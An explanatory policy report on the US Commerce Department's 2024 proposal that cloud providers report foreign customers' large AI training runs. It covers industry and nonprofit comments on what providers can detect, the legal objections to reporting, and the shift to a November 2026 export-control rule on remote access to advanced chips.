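# What Amazon, Microsoft and Google told the US Commerce Department about detecting AI training on their clouds

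## What the 2024 proposal asked cloud providers to report

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. The rule would require them to establish who their foreign customers are and to tell the government when one trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model on their machines. Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The three "hyperscalers", Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, had the most at stake. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts their combined share at about two-thirds of a world market of roughly $180 billion.

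A cloud company could report training to BIS only if it can tell, or find out, what its customers are computing. That depends on exactly what it rents to them.

### Who controls which layer

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic thing a cloud company sells. It consists of processors, storage and network connections, on which customers run software they choose. BIS took its legal definition from *Executive Order 13984* (2021), signed by President Trump. Under that definition, the customer typically "does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware" but controls the operating system, the storage and the applications. The provider has the building, the power supply, the machines and the cables between them.

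The definition covers several kinds of service. In a virtualized service, several customers share one physical machine and each gets a slice that behaves like a separate computer, while in a dedicated or bare-metal service one customer gets the whole machine. Some services are managed, meaning the provider handles part of the configuration, and in others the provider only keeps the machine available. A provider presumably learns more about a customer whose system it helps configure, but the same duties would apply to all of these services.

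A cloud provider can bill a customer accurately without knowing what program the customer runs. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists metering among the defining features of cloud computing. The provider's system measures how much storage, processing or bandwidth a customer uses, and both sides can see the figure. If a company rents a thousand servers with AI chips for thirty days, the provider bills it for 720,000 server-hours. The bill would be the same whether the company trained a language model, ran a model that was already trained (this is called inference) or simulated the weather.

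### From hackers' servers to AI training

Trump signed the 2021 order, which does not mention AI, on January 19, the day before he left office and shortly after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack. In that hack, operators linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, then move on and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers, which sell American cloud services to their own customers, make these hackers even harder to trace. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, payments, contact details and the IP addresses they log in from.

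The Commerce Department held a first consultation in September 2021, according to the BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Allison and Triolo write that the work then stalled amid industry pushback.

AI came in with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later. Section 4.2(a) concerned companies that develop the most capable models, and had them report on their own work. Section 4.2(c) had cloud providers report on somebody else's. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring a report whenever a foreign person "transacts" with a US provider to train a large model that could be of use in malicious cyber activity. The ninetieth day was a Sunday, and BIS published on the Monday. (The order is no longer in force: the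 Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as rescinded.)

By then, Chinese access to advanced chips was a worry alongside hacking. Export controls issued in October 2022 and October 2023 had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the chips through the cloud. In *New Know-Your-Customer and Reporting Rules Proposed for Cloud Providers* (2024), the law firm Sidley interpreted the proposal as aimed at this gap, although BIS did not name China in the proposal.

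The proposed rule combined the two orders. The customer identification program, often called know-your-customer or KYC, came from the first. Each provider would need a written procedure for collecting and verifying the identities of its foreign customers and the people who own or control them, and would certify its program to the Commerce Department every year. A provider could be exempted from these requirements if it ran a program to deter abuse that met the department's standards. Sidley points out that the exemption did not cover the duty to report AI training, which came from the second order.

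### The reporting duty, step by step

BIS expected the rule to directly affect about 25 core providers, though its upper estimate also included almost 2,000 resellers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The duty covered services that American companies sell anywhere in the world. At the time, the department interpreted it as excluding their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024).

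The proposal would require providers to report each "covered transaction". DWT (2024), also a law firm, quotes the two kinds. The first is any deal with a foreign customer, or with someone acting for one, that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model. The second is a deal whose original terms would not lead to such training, but which now does or could because the arrangements later changed.

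The phrase "could result in" is broader than Biden's order, which concerns a foreign person who transacts with a provider *to train* a model, so the customer's purpose matters. Read alone, BIS's wording covers any foreign customer who rents enough hardware, whatever the customer plans to do with it. The customer also did not have to intend any harm. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) notes that it was enough that someone "could" use the model maliciously.

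A second test narrows this considerably, because providers had to report only transactions of which they had "knowledge", a term BIS borrowed from export control law. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (Gibson Dunn, 2024) explains that the term includes awareness that something is highly probable, and that the government may infer this awareness from willful blindness. A provider therefore could not protect itself with a policy of never asking.

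The proposal is less clear about how hard a provider had to look. A knowledge standard does not by itself require a provider to search for foreign customers who train covered models. But the annual certification had to describe the provider's procedures for identifying those customers, so the provider would probably have needed some. BIS also asked the public which "red flags", if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a covered model. When companies wrote their comments, BIS had therefore not settled whether a very large order for AI chips would count as a warning sign.

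The worked examples do not settle it either. Nixon Peabody (2024), whose client note goes through the duty in most detail, gives three:

- A foreign company signs an agreement with a US provider to train a model, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of credits for its own computing infrastructure, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend them on training a covered model.
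- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer. The model is below the line at first, but changes made after training starts give the US company reason to believe that it will cross it.

In each of these cases, the American side gets its information from a contract, from a business relationship or from doing the training itself. None involves a customer who orders machines through a website without saying what they are for, which is the kind of customer a provider would have to detect.

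The proposal gave providers 15 calendar days to file a report after a covered transaction occurred or they knew of one. If the Commerce Department asked follow-up questions, they had another 15 days to answer. DWT and Sidley give the maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation, and Gibson Dunn gives it as $364,992 after adjustment for inflation, or in either case twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

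The report itself had two parts, one about the customer and one about the training run. Allison and Triolo draw a line through its contents that matters more for the question of detection. Providers collect names, addresses and other basic details as a matter of course, and they can see when a customer uses a lot of computing capacity. For how a customer trains and tests a model, and whether intruders have ever got into its systems, they would probably have to rely on the customer's own account. Applied item by item, the division looks roughly like this:

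| Item in the report | Where a provider would get it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, means of payment | Account and billing records |
| Internet addresses and times of access | Its own access records |
| Owners behind a corporate customer | The customer, with some checking |
| Model of AI chip used (the law firms' wording is garbled here) | Its own inventory |
| Estimated number of operations in the run | A ceiling from the capacity rented; the real figure from the customer |
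| Expected start and end of the run | Rental dates as a hint; otherwise the customer |
| Training practices and details of the model | The customer |
| Security practices and past breaches | The customer |

The upper rows cover roughly what any business knows about a large account. A provider could not learn the last two from metering usage, however accurate the metering. For the rows on operations and dates, the provider has part of the answer. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so it can work out the most computing the customer could have done. It can't tell from this whether all of that computing went into one model.

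When a US provider sells through a foreign reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, and the company that trains the model is the reseller's customer. BIS therefore proposed that each provider require its foreign resellers to report covered transactions to it within 15 days, under the same knowledge standard. The provider would then have to forward each report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. As Nixon Peabody and Gibson Dunn describe the proposal, the two deadlines can conflict, because the reseller's can start when it learns of the training, while the provider's starts with the transaction. If a reseller learned of the training more than 30 days after the transaction, the provider would miss its deadline through no fault of its own.

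A provider would also have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied. If it received evidence that a reseller had not, it would have to notify the reseller and ask it to prove compliance or fix the problem. If the reseller did neither, the provider would have to suspend the service. In effect, the provider would oversee its resellers' customers, with whom it had no contract.

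### Which models counted

These requirements applied only to large AI models whose capabilities might be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". BIS defined such a model as one that meets the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or has other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with or automate some part of a cyberattack. Its examples range from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Biden's order, which defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model still meets this definition if it has safeguards against misuse.

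A cloud provider could do little with most of this, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and a report might be due within 15 days of the signing of a contract. In practice, providers would therefore have to rely mainly on the technical conditions, which BIS left for the Secretary of Commerce to publish later and revise as the technology changed. According to the proposal, as quoted by the consultancy Ankura (2024), these conditions "may include the compute used to pre-train the model". The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* (2024), warned that under a broad definition the department could receive reports on nearly every foreign party that trains an AI model.

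There was an interim figure, in section 4.2(c)(iii) of Biden's order. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model counted if it met both of these conditions:

- It requires more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.)
- Its developer trains it on a cluster of machines in a single data center, connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

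For developers reporting on their own work, the order uses similar figures, but either a model or a cluster can trigger reporting by itself. For foreign cloud customers, both conditions must be met, which makes the test narrower. A cluster that just meets the second condition would need a million seconds at full speed, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 percent of it the same run takes 29 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, the cluster has 100,000 chips. A customer with 50,000 such chips could reach the same total in twice the time and stay outside the interim test. So could a customer who split the work between two smaller data centers.

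A provider is in a good position to judge the second condition because it built the cluster. The first depends on how the customer uses the cluster. Renting 100,000 chips for two months gives a customer enough capacity to pass 10^26 operations, but the customer may use it to train a dozen smaller models or to run inference, neither of which would be a covered training run. The provider might still have to report the deal because of the words "could result in".

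BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal, including the definition of a covered model. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, with 522 submissions, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump.

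## What the companies and their associations said they could not see or report

Amazon and Microsoft both commented on the proposed rule in 2024. The passages the press quoted from their filings are about collecting data on foreign customers, and don't show whether either company told the Commerce Department anything about detecting AI training.

Amazon argued that the rule would be ineffective and would work against the government's security aims. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company warned that customers might move to foreign cloud providers or to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning their own servers. Amazon also expected the rule to divert resources from better ways of fighting abuse. The warning about foreign providers is more plausible for an ordinary business customer than for one who needs 100,000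 AI chips in one place, since presumably very few companies outside the United States could have rented out such a cluster in 2024.

Microsoft asked the department in an April 29 filing to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). It wanted to minimize what providers must collect from their customers. This argument is also about customer identification.

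It is unclear whether Google filed its own comments in 2024. Its known position alongside Microsoft comes from the Commerce Department's first consultation, two years before President Biden's order addressed AI training. *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*, by Friedman in Inside Cybersecurity (November 1, 2021), reports that the two companies asked the department to walk back its identity checks, saying they already had measures against abuse.

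The detailed claims about what a provider can see come from trade associations. An association speaks for many companies, so its claims do not show what Amazon, Microsoft or Google believes. BSA (2024), a software industry group, lists Microsoft as a member but not Amazon or Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, cites an award to Google Cloud as evidence of its members' standing in cloud security, which implies that Google is a member. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) are small or medium-sized companies. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, mentions "global cloud computing companies" among the Chamber's members without naming any. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), and the Consumer Technology Association (2024) do not name their cloud members either, and the US-China Business Council's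 *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* names no members.

These associations mix four claims about what may stop a provider from reporting: it has no technical means of seeing what customers run on its machines, it has promised not to look, it cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, or the law forbids it to tell the government what it knows. The claims differ in how much of the proposed reporting they would rule out. For example, a provider that knows nothing about a customer's model could still report that a particular foreign company has been renting 50,000 AI chips since March.

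### Seeing what a customer runs

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the strongest technical claim, writing that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" on their servers and so cannot know when a customer is training any AI model. BSA made a narrower claim while discussing reporting thresholds. It said providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers are using large amounts of computing for.

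SIIA wrote that the only things a provider will normally see that bear on a customer's model are how much computing capacity the customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. The Consumer Technology Association named the same two things. Voci added the period of use and wrote that a provider can see whether the chips fall into 3A090.a, an export control category for advanced chips.

The Chamber wanted providers to report only when a foreign customer uses a certain amount of such capacity within a limited time "to train a model", and it described its criteria as the only ones that providers can normally see. But a provider cannot tell from these figures, or from a bill, that the customer is training anything. If BSA is right, the provider would have to learn that from the customer.

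The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's claim is hard to reconcile with another part of its filing. To show that providers already fight abuse, the coalition quotes 2021 comments from the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, that describe "automated processes to analyze metadata and compare account usage to historical behavior". Metadata here means records about a customer's activity, not the customer's own files and programs. The coalition also cites the proactive strategies against abuse described in Microsoft's 2021 filing. CCIA lists "blackbox monitoring", which generally means observing a system from outside, among the practices of leading providers.

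So at least some providers do monitor activity on their customers' accounts to catch criminals, and "no means to monitor" is too strong as a general description of the industry, especially for the largest companies. Those providers may still be unable to recognize AI training this way. An account that sends spam or attacks other computers affects people outside the cloud, who may complain, whereas a training run can stay entirely within the rented machines.

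The argument that providers could not see training also has a logical problem, because the proposed duty covered only transactions of which the provider had "knowledge". A provider with no way of knowing that a customer was training a model would have had nothing to report and would have broken no rule. The associations had more reason to worry that "knowledge" and "could result in" might be read broadly. SIIA argued that almost any purchase of computing could eventually lead to a customer training a large model, so a provider would have to investigate virtually everyone who bought capacity. BIS could have removed much of that problem by changing the wording, without enabling providers to see more of their customers' workloads.

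When a provider knows that a foreign customer will train a model above the threshold, for example because the contract says so, it must report the customer's training and security practices, including any theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). SIIA called the AI reporting requirements "almost impossible" to meet because providers do not have this information, and Voci and BSA also said that providers lack it. CCIA joined ten other associations in telling the department that providers have no ready access to it, but in its own filing CCIA said only that AI reporting would compromise trust in American providers.

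This claim is believable and consistent with Allison and Triolo's view that providers would probably have to rely on customers for such details. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association both expected customers to refuse to share them, because customers consider details of their models highly confidential.

Without the customer's cooperation, a provider would therefore be unable to report much about the model. It could still report the customer's identity and capacity, at least for direct sales. This is harder with foreign resellers because, as BSA pointed out, American providers cannot see into a reseller's environment. They know how much capacity the reseller takes, but not necessarily who ends up with it. Resellers also have a commercial reason not to tell them. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, customers' contact details are valuable to resellers, who would risk undercutting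 their own business by giving them to the owner of the infrastructure.

### Promises not to look

The US-China Business Council said that providers generally have no visibility into their customers' workloads "for privacy and security reasons". It said customers keep extremely sensitive data on the providers' machines and would not do so if the providers could view it. The council is describing a choice about how to run a cloud service, which does not show that providers would be unable to look at workloads on their hardware if they decided to.

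BSA is more explicit, saying that many providers deliberately limit their own access to customers' data and that many have signed contracts barring them from it except in narrow circumstances. It adds that some countries' laws impose further restrictions. The exception for narrow circumstances suggests that providers can access the data when a contract allows it, though BSA does not say what they could then see. In the same passage, it says that providers "lack the technical means" to supply some of the information, without saying which information or why. The filing therefore leaves unclear how much of what providers cannot see is due to technical limits rather than contracts.

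Such a promise can be nearly as hard for a business to get around as a technical barrier. A bank is unlikely to put its records on another company's servers if that company reserves the right to read them. SIIA said more generally that obtaining details of customers' AI training would be "at odds with the IaaS business model". Existing contracts do not provide for the new reports, so providers would almost certainly have to renegotiate with foreign customers and resellers. Some customers would refuse, and the provider could then either drop them or go without information the government demanded.

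Still, companies can change contracts, and a regulation can give them a reason to. SIIA's argument concerns the burden of doing so. That burden would be heavy if the government wanted providers to inspect workloads, but much lighter if it wanted them to count servers, because a provider can check how many chips a customer is renting without opening the customer's files. A contract might also treat the customer's usage as confidential, but the provider would still have the figure and would only be barred from sharing it.

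The US-China Business Council said that contracts and laws at home and abroad limit how providers collect, keep and disclose personal identification data. Voci noted that many privacy laws can cover email and IP addresses as well as names. These rules could complicate even a short report, especially one that names the individuals who own a corporate customer. They are a reason for BIS to ask for less personal data, but they have little effect on whether a provider can report how much capacity a company rents.

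### Judging whether a model is dangerous

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that even if providers could monitor the software on their servers, they probably lack staff who could tell whether it meets the government's technical conditions, because they are infrastructure providers and "not artificial intelligence companies". This is plausible for a small web host, but not for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all develop AI models themselves. Their expertise would still be of limited use without access to the customer's model, so they are limited mainly by what they can see and what they have promised not to look at.

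The associations had a better argument about BIS's definition of a covered model. The coalition objected that any AI model in the wrong hands "could" aid a cyberattack, even one that only generates phone numbers to dial. BSA objected to the assumption that a provider would know whether a customer's training could lead to misinformation or social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up access. SIIA said providers cannot anticipate how anyone will use a model.

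The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on privacy and technology policy, reached a similar conclusion. It argued that people could already use widely available coding models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It cited a report by Microsoft and OpenAI that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". BIS's wording left it unclear which large models would *not* count as potentially dangerous.

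A provider could not apply such a definition consistently, however much it knew, but it could apply a numerical threshold, at least to the capacity a customer rents. The Consumer Technology Association objected that computing capacity is only a rough guide to a model's size and abilities and a weak indicator of risk, although it accepted that nobody had a better benchmark yet. Its evidence is poor because the footnote concerns FLOPS, or operations *per second*, which measures hardware speed, while the 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations. The broader point is sound, but it concerns what the government would learn from a capacity report, and a provider can file one without assessing risk.

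### What the law allows a provider to pass on

Most of these objections would not rule out a report of identity and capacity. The main obstacle to such a report is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. Six days before the comment period closed, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the proposal conflicted with the act. Litt had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. Salgado had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department and then directed law enforcement and information security at Google, but he had left by then, so the article is not a Google statement.

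The argument is that the Act covers most cloud infrastructure because it applies to a "remote computing service", which it defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public by electronic means. The Act forbids such a service to give a government body records about a customer unless the government uses the proper legal process or one of a few exceptions applies. The proposed rule would have required providers to send such records to the Commerce Department without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

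SIIA pointed out that a regulation, such as the one BIS proposed, cannot override a statute. But the proposal rested partly on a statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in a national emergency. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the act's general provisions cannot override the specific protections of the Stored Communications Act.

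The level of protection depends on the type of information. BSA went through the proposed report and sorted its contents roughly as follows:

| Item in the report | Category under the Act | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment | Basic subscriber information | A subpoena |
| IP addresses and times of access | Basic subscriber information, according to BSA; the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that stronger protection may apply | A subpoena, or perhaps a court order |
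| Size and dates of the training run, training practices, security practices | Other records, or "content" if they reveal the substance of a communication | A court order, or a warrant for content |

The legal objection thus applies to the items that a provider can most easily see. Names and payment details have the weakest protection of the three groups, but a provider still may not volunteer them to the government. How the Act classifies computing capacity is less clear. Basic subscriber information includes a customer's length of service and the types of service used, which might cover the fact that a company has rented AI servers since a certain date, but the exact number of chips could be a more protected record. The Act would restrict disclosure of that number either way, because it is information about a customer.

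Critics differed in how firmly they made this objection. Voci asked the government to explain how the rule could be reconciled with the Act. BSA wrote that the rule "appears to violate" the Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology said that complying with the rule would require violating the Act, and the Global Network Initiative called the conflict "direct" in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). The objection is more credible because a privacy nonprofit raised it as well as trade associations.

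SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association raised a second legal objection, about IP addresses. SIIA argued that requiring providers to log their foreign customers' IP addresses from now on would amount to making them install pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which is illegal without a court order. The Consumer Technology Association said only that the rule "may" have this effect. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone, and a trap-and-trace device recorded where calls came from. American law now applies the same restrictions to the routing and addressing information of internet traffic.

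Providers already keep access records for their own purposes, so the objection must be to being compelled by the government to log access. It applies to one part of the customer file, the IP addresses, and BIS could have avoided the problem by leaving them out. It does not apply to the number of chips a customer rents, which is not routing or addressing information.

The Stored Communications Act would be harder to avoid, but it does not keep the information from the government altogether. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Act does not stop providers from collecting and keeping customer records under the proposed identification program. Investigators could then obtain subscriber information with a subpoena in a criminal case, an administrative subpoena where a law provides for one, or a national security letter, which is a written demand used in terrorism and counterintelligence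 investigations. But an investigator has to know whom to ask about, and BIS wanted the reports to learn about training runs it had not already heard of.

The Act also has an exception for consent, but the Center for Democracy & Technology said it did not apply here, and BSA found that none of the Act's exceptions suited the proposed reports. Neither discussed whether a provider could require customers to consent to a short report before renting a very large cluster. If the law recognized such consent, a provider could lawfully report who the customer was and how much capacity it had rented. The remaining question would be how many foreign customers would agree.

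## What the industry proposed instead, and what the government did

BSA suggested that foreign customers report to the government themselves, which would avoid the Stored Communications Act's restrictions on what providers disclose about their customers. A customer would file a notice when it had access to a set amount of computing, and the provider would only check that the customer had filed.

BSA wanted the duty to apply only above "a very large, and defined, amount of training compute", and gave the 10^26 operations in Biden's order as an example. It accepted that any such threshold would catch customers who use a lot of capacity for something else and miss small but powerful models.

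Under this plan, a provider would need to know whether a customer is foreign, how much capacity it rents and whether it has filed its notice, but nothing about the model. A customer that did not file would risk being caught, because the provider can count the machines it supplies. BSA does not explain what the provider should do about a missing notice. Telling the government would mean disclosing a customer record, which is the original problem, so the provider would probably have to refuse the capacity until the customer filed. A dishonest customer would have a better chance of avoiding detection by posing as an American company, or by renting from several providers so that none of them saw enough capacity to expect a notice. BIS may also have lacked the authority to adopt the plan, because Biden's order required providers, not customers, to report.

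### Thresholds, countries and certificates

A threshold of 10^26 operations needs a time limit, because any large account's running total will eventually reach it. Voci, for the Chamber of Commerce, proposed three months as an example. The Chamber also wanted to exclude fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and to have providers report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure. Limiting the reports this way would have dealt with the complaint that providers know nothing about a customer's training or security practices.

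The time limit creates a loophole, though. Suppose a customer rents 12,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second. Over three months, those chips can perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. If the customer trains one model at 40 percent of full speed, the model passes 10^26 operations after about eight months, and the provider never has to report it. Few commercial developers would want to wait that long, but someone trying to avoid notice might.

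The Chamber also asked BIS to require AI reports only about customers based in specific countries of concern, and eleven associations, including the Chamber, made the same suggestion in a joint letter. The associations worried about alienating allies whose companies use American clouds. To apply the limit, a provider would have to know where a customer is based. It would also have to know who owns the customer, because otherwise a Chinese developer could avoid being reported by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

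This suggestion fits badly with the Chamber's view of identity checks. Voci wanted BIS to eliminate or significantly narrow the customer identification program, partly because criminals can easily falsify their names and locations. If so, they can also easily evade a rule limited to certain countries. But a company that needs thousands of AI chips for months is harder to disguise than a hacker who needs one server and a prepaid card, so identity checks may work better for AI training than for the hacking they were designed to stop.

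The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted BIS to withdraw the proposal. Failing that, it asked for a safe harbor under which a customer would certify whether its model met the government's conditions and the provider could rely on that certificate. The request followed from the coalition's claim that providers cannot monitor workloads. The provider would need to know only what the customer had certified, so a dishonest customer could conceal an entire training run by falsely answering "no".

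A rule could make such certificates more useful by withdrawing the protection when the provider should have known that a certificate was false. Elsewhere in its filing, the coalition cites a federal regulation that works this way. It lets video distributors rely on certificates from the companies that make the programs, and a distributor is not responsible for a false certificate unless it "knows or should have known" that it is false. Under a similar rule for AI, if a customer with 50,000 AI chips claimed to be hosting a few websites, the provider could not accept the claim. But the provider would then again have to look at how much capacity the customer rents.

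The coalition's safe harbors for identity checks were even looser. For services not aimed at the mass market, it proposed letting a provider treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American IP address. A foreign customer could appear to have one by using a virtual private network, which makes internet traffic seem to come from somewhere else. If BIS had used the same test for AI reports, which covered only foreign customers, foreign developers who wanted to hide their training could have avoided being reported within minutes.

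### Security practices and separate rules

Several associations wanted programs to deter abuse rather than identity checks. They relied on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee concluded that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. Voci wanted the government to develop best practices with industry and exempt providers that followed them from the identity rules. BSA suggested exempting providers that held recognized cybersecurity certificates, without requiring a formal application.

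This may be good advice about hackers, but it does little about AI training. A provider running such a program needs to recognize attacks, fraud and stolen accounts. A customer who pays its bills and quietly trains a model is involved in none of these, so it could avoid detection without lying to the provider.

BSA and the Chamber also asked the department to implement the two executive orders through separate rules. BSA pointed out that the 2021 order concerned misuse of the cloud, while Biden's was partly about managing legitimate use. Separate rules would have given BIS more time to define a covered model, but they would not have changed what a provider can see.

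None of these proposals can be attributed to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The passages the press quoted from Amazon's and Microsoft's filings contain no alternative for reporting AI training.

### Georgetown's advice

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed with the industry about where to start. They wanted BIS to go ahead with the customer identification program and hold back the AI reports until allied countries agreed to adopt matching rules. They accepted that identity checks would not stop every malicious customer, but thought identifying customers was a necessary first step in addressing both hacking and AI training.

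Their reason for delaying the AI reports was close to the industry's. Foreign developers might move to non-American providers, and allies might object to the US government collecting information about their companies' models. The argument is more persuasive from researchers who supported the identity checks than from associations that opposed most of the proposal.

They also recommended a computing threshold, which they called imperfect but probably the best option. Providers would screen for customers above it, and BIS would adjust it as developers found ways to train with less computing. They warned that a developer might split a training run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. No single provider could detect this from its own records.

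Feldgoise and Dohmen's most basic criticism was that BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor training. A criminal can use an existing open model without training anything, as some had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. They suggested that BIS might target malicious activity more precisely by identifying where customers *run* dangerous models, if that was technically possible. Providers would then have to recognize particular uses of a model, which is probably harder than recognizing a large training run.

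### What became of the proposal

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left in place Trump's own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks. It is unclear whether BIS later finalized the proposed identity checks, withdrew them or left them pending.

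BIS turned to export controls instead. Five days before the revocation, it had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. On May 13, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The agency had determined that access to such chips for training could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other listed countries.

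According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a company may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it has "knowledge" that the provider will use them to train models for parties from those countries, and that a model will serve one of these military purposes. Foreign companies that train such models risk being added to the Entity List even if they have broken no rule, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The list restricts exports to the companies on it.

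This guidance did depend on training and its purpose, but chip exporters are badly placed to know either. They are one step further from the workload than the cloud provider, and would have to know what the provider's customers were going to train and why. Under the knowledge standard, the guidance would mostly catch exporters who had been told this or had ignored obvious signs.

Meanwhile, the rules still treated renting chips differently from buying them. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its office in another country. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule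 on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not get chips delivered to its own data center in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a nearby data center.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS moved to close this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It has been in force since November 19, 2026, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

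The rule applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or transfers them abroad. They need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in one of the listed countries, or to a company whose ultimate parent is. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides on applications case by case. The differences from the 2024 proposal are large:

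| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country |
| Activity covered | Training a large model that could aid cyberattacks | Almost any use of enough advanced chips |
| Who must act | US cloud providers, partly through foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data center owners or operators, American or foreign |
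| What they must do | Report the training | Get a license |

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The cluster in Biden's interim test would need 100,000. Even at full speed, 750 chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule covers customers far too small to have counted in 2024.

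The rule therefore depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, so an operator does not have to find out whether the customer is training a model. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives both the training and the running of advanced models as reasons for the rule. (It calls them "SI" models, for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the term AI.) In 2024 the Chamber asked for something similar, a rule based on a set amount of capacity on controlled chips for customers from countries of concern. But the Chamber wanted operators to report very large customers, while BIS now requires them to get permission to serve fairly small ones.

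The rule also depends on the kind of identity checks that the industry resisted. Data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A data center that rents to a startup in Singapore, for example, has to check whether the startup has a Chinese parent. BIS requires a license when a data center starts providing significant computing to a listed company, even if the chips were exported legally and nobody planned this at the time. Data centers that served such companies before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

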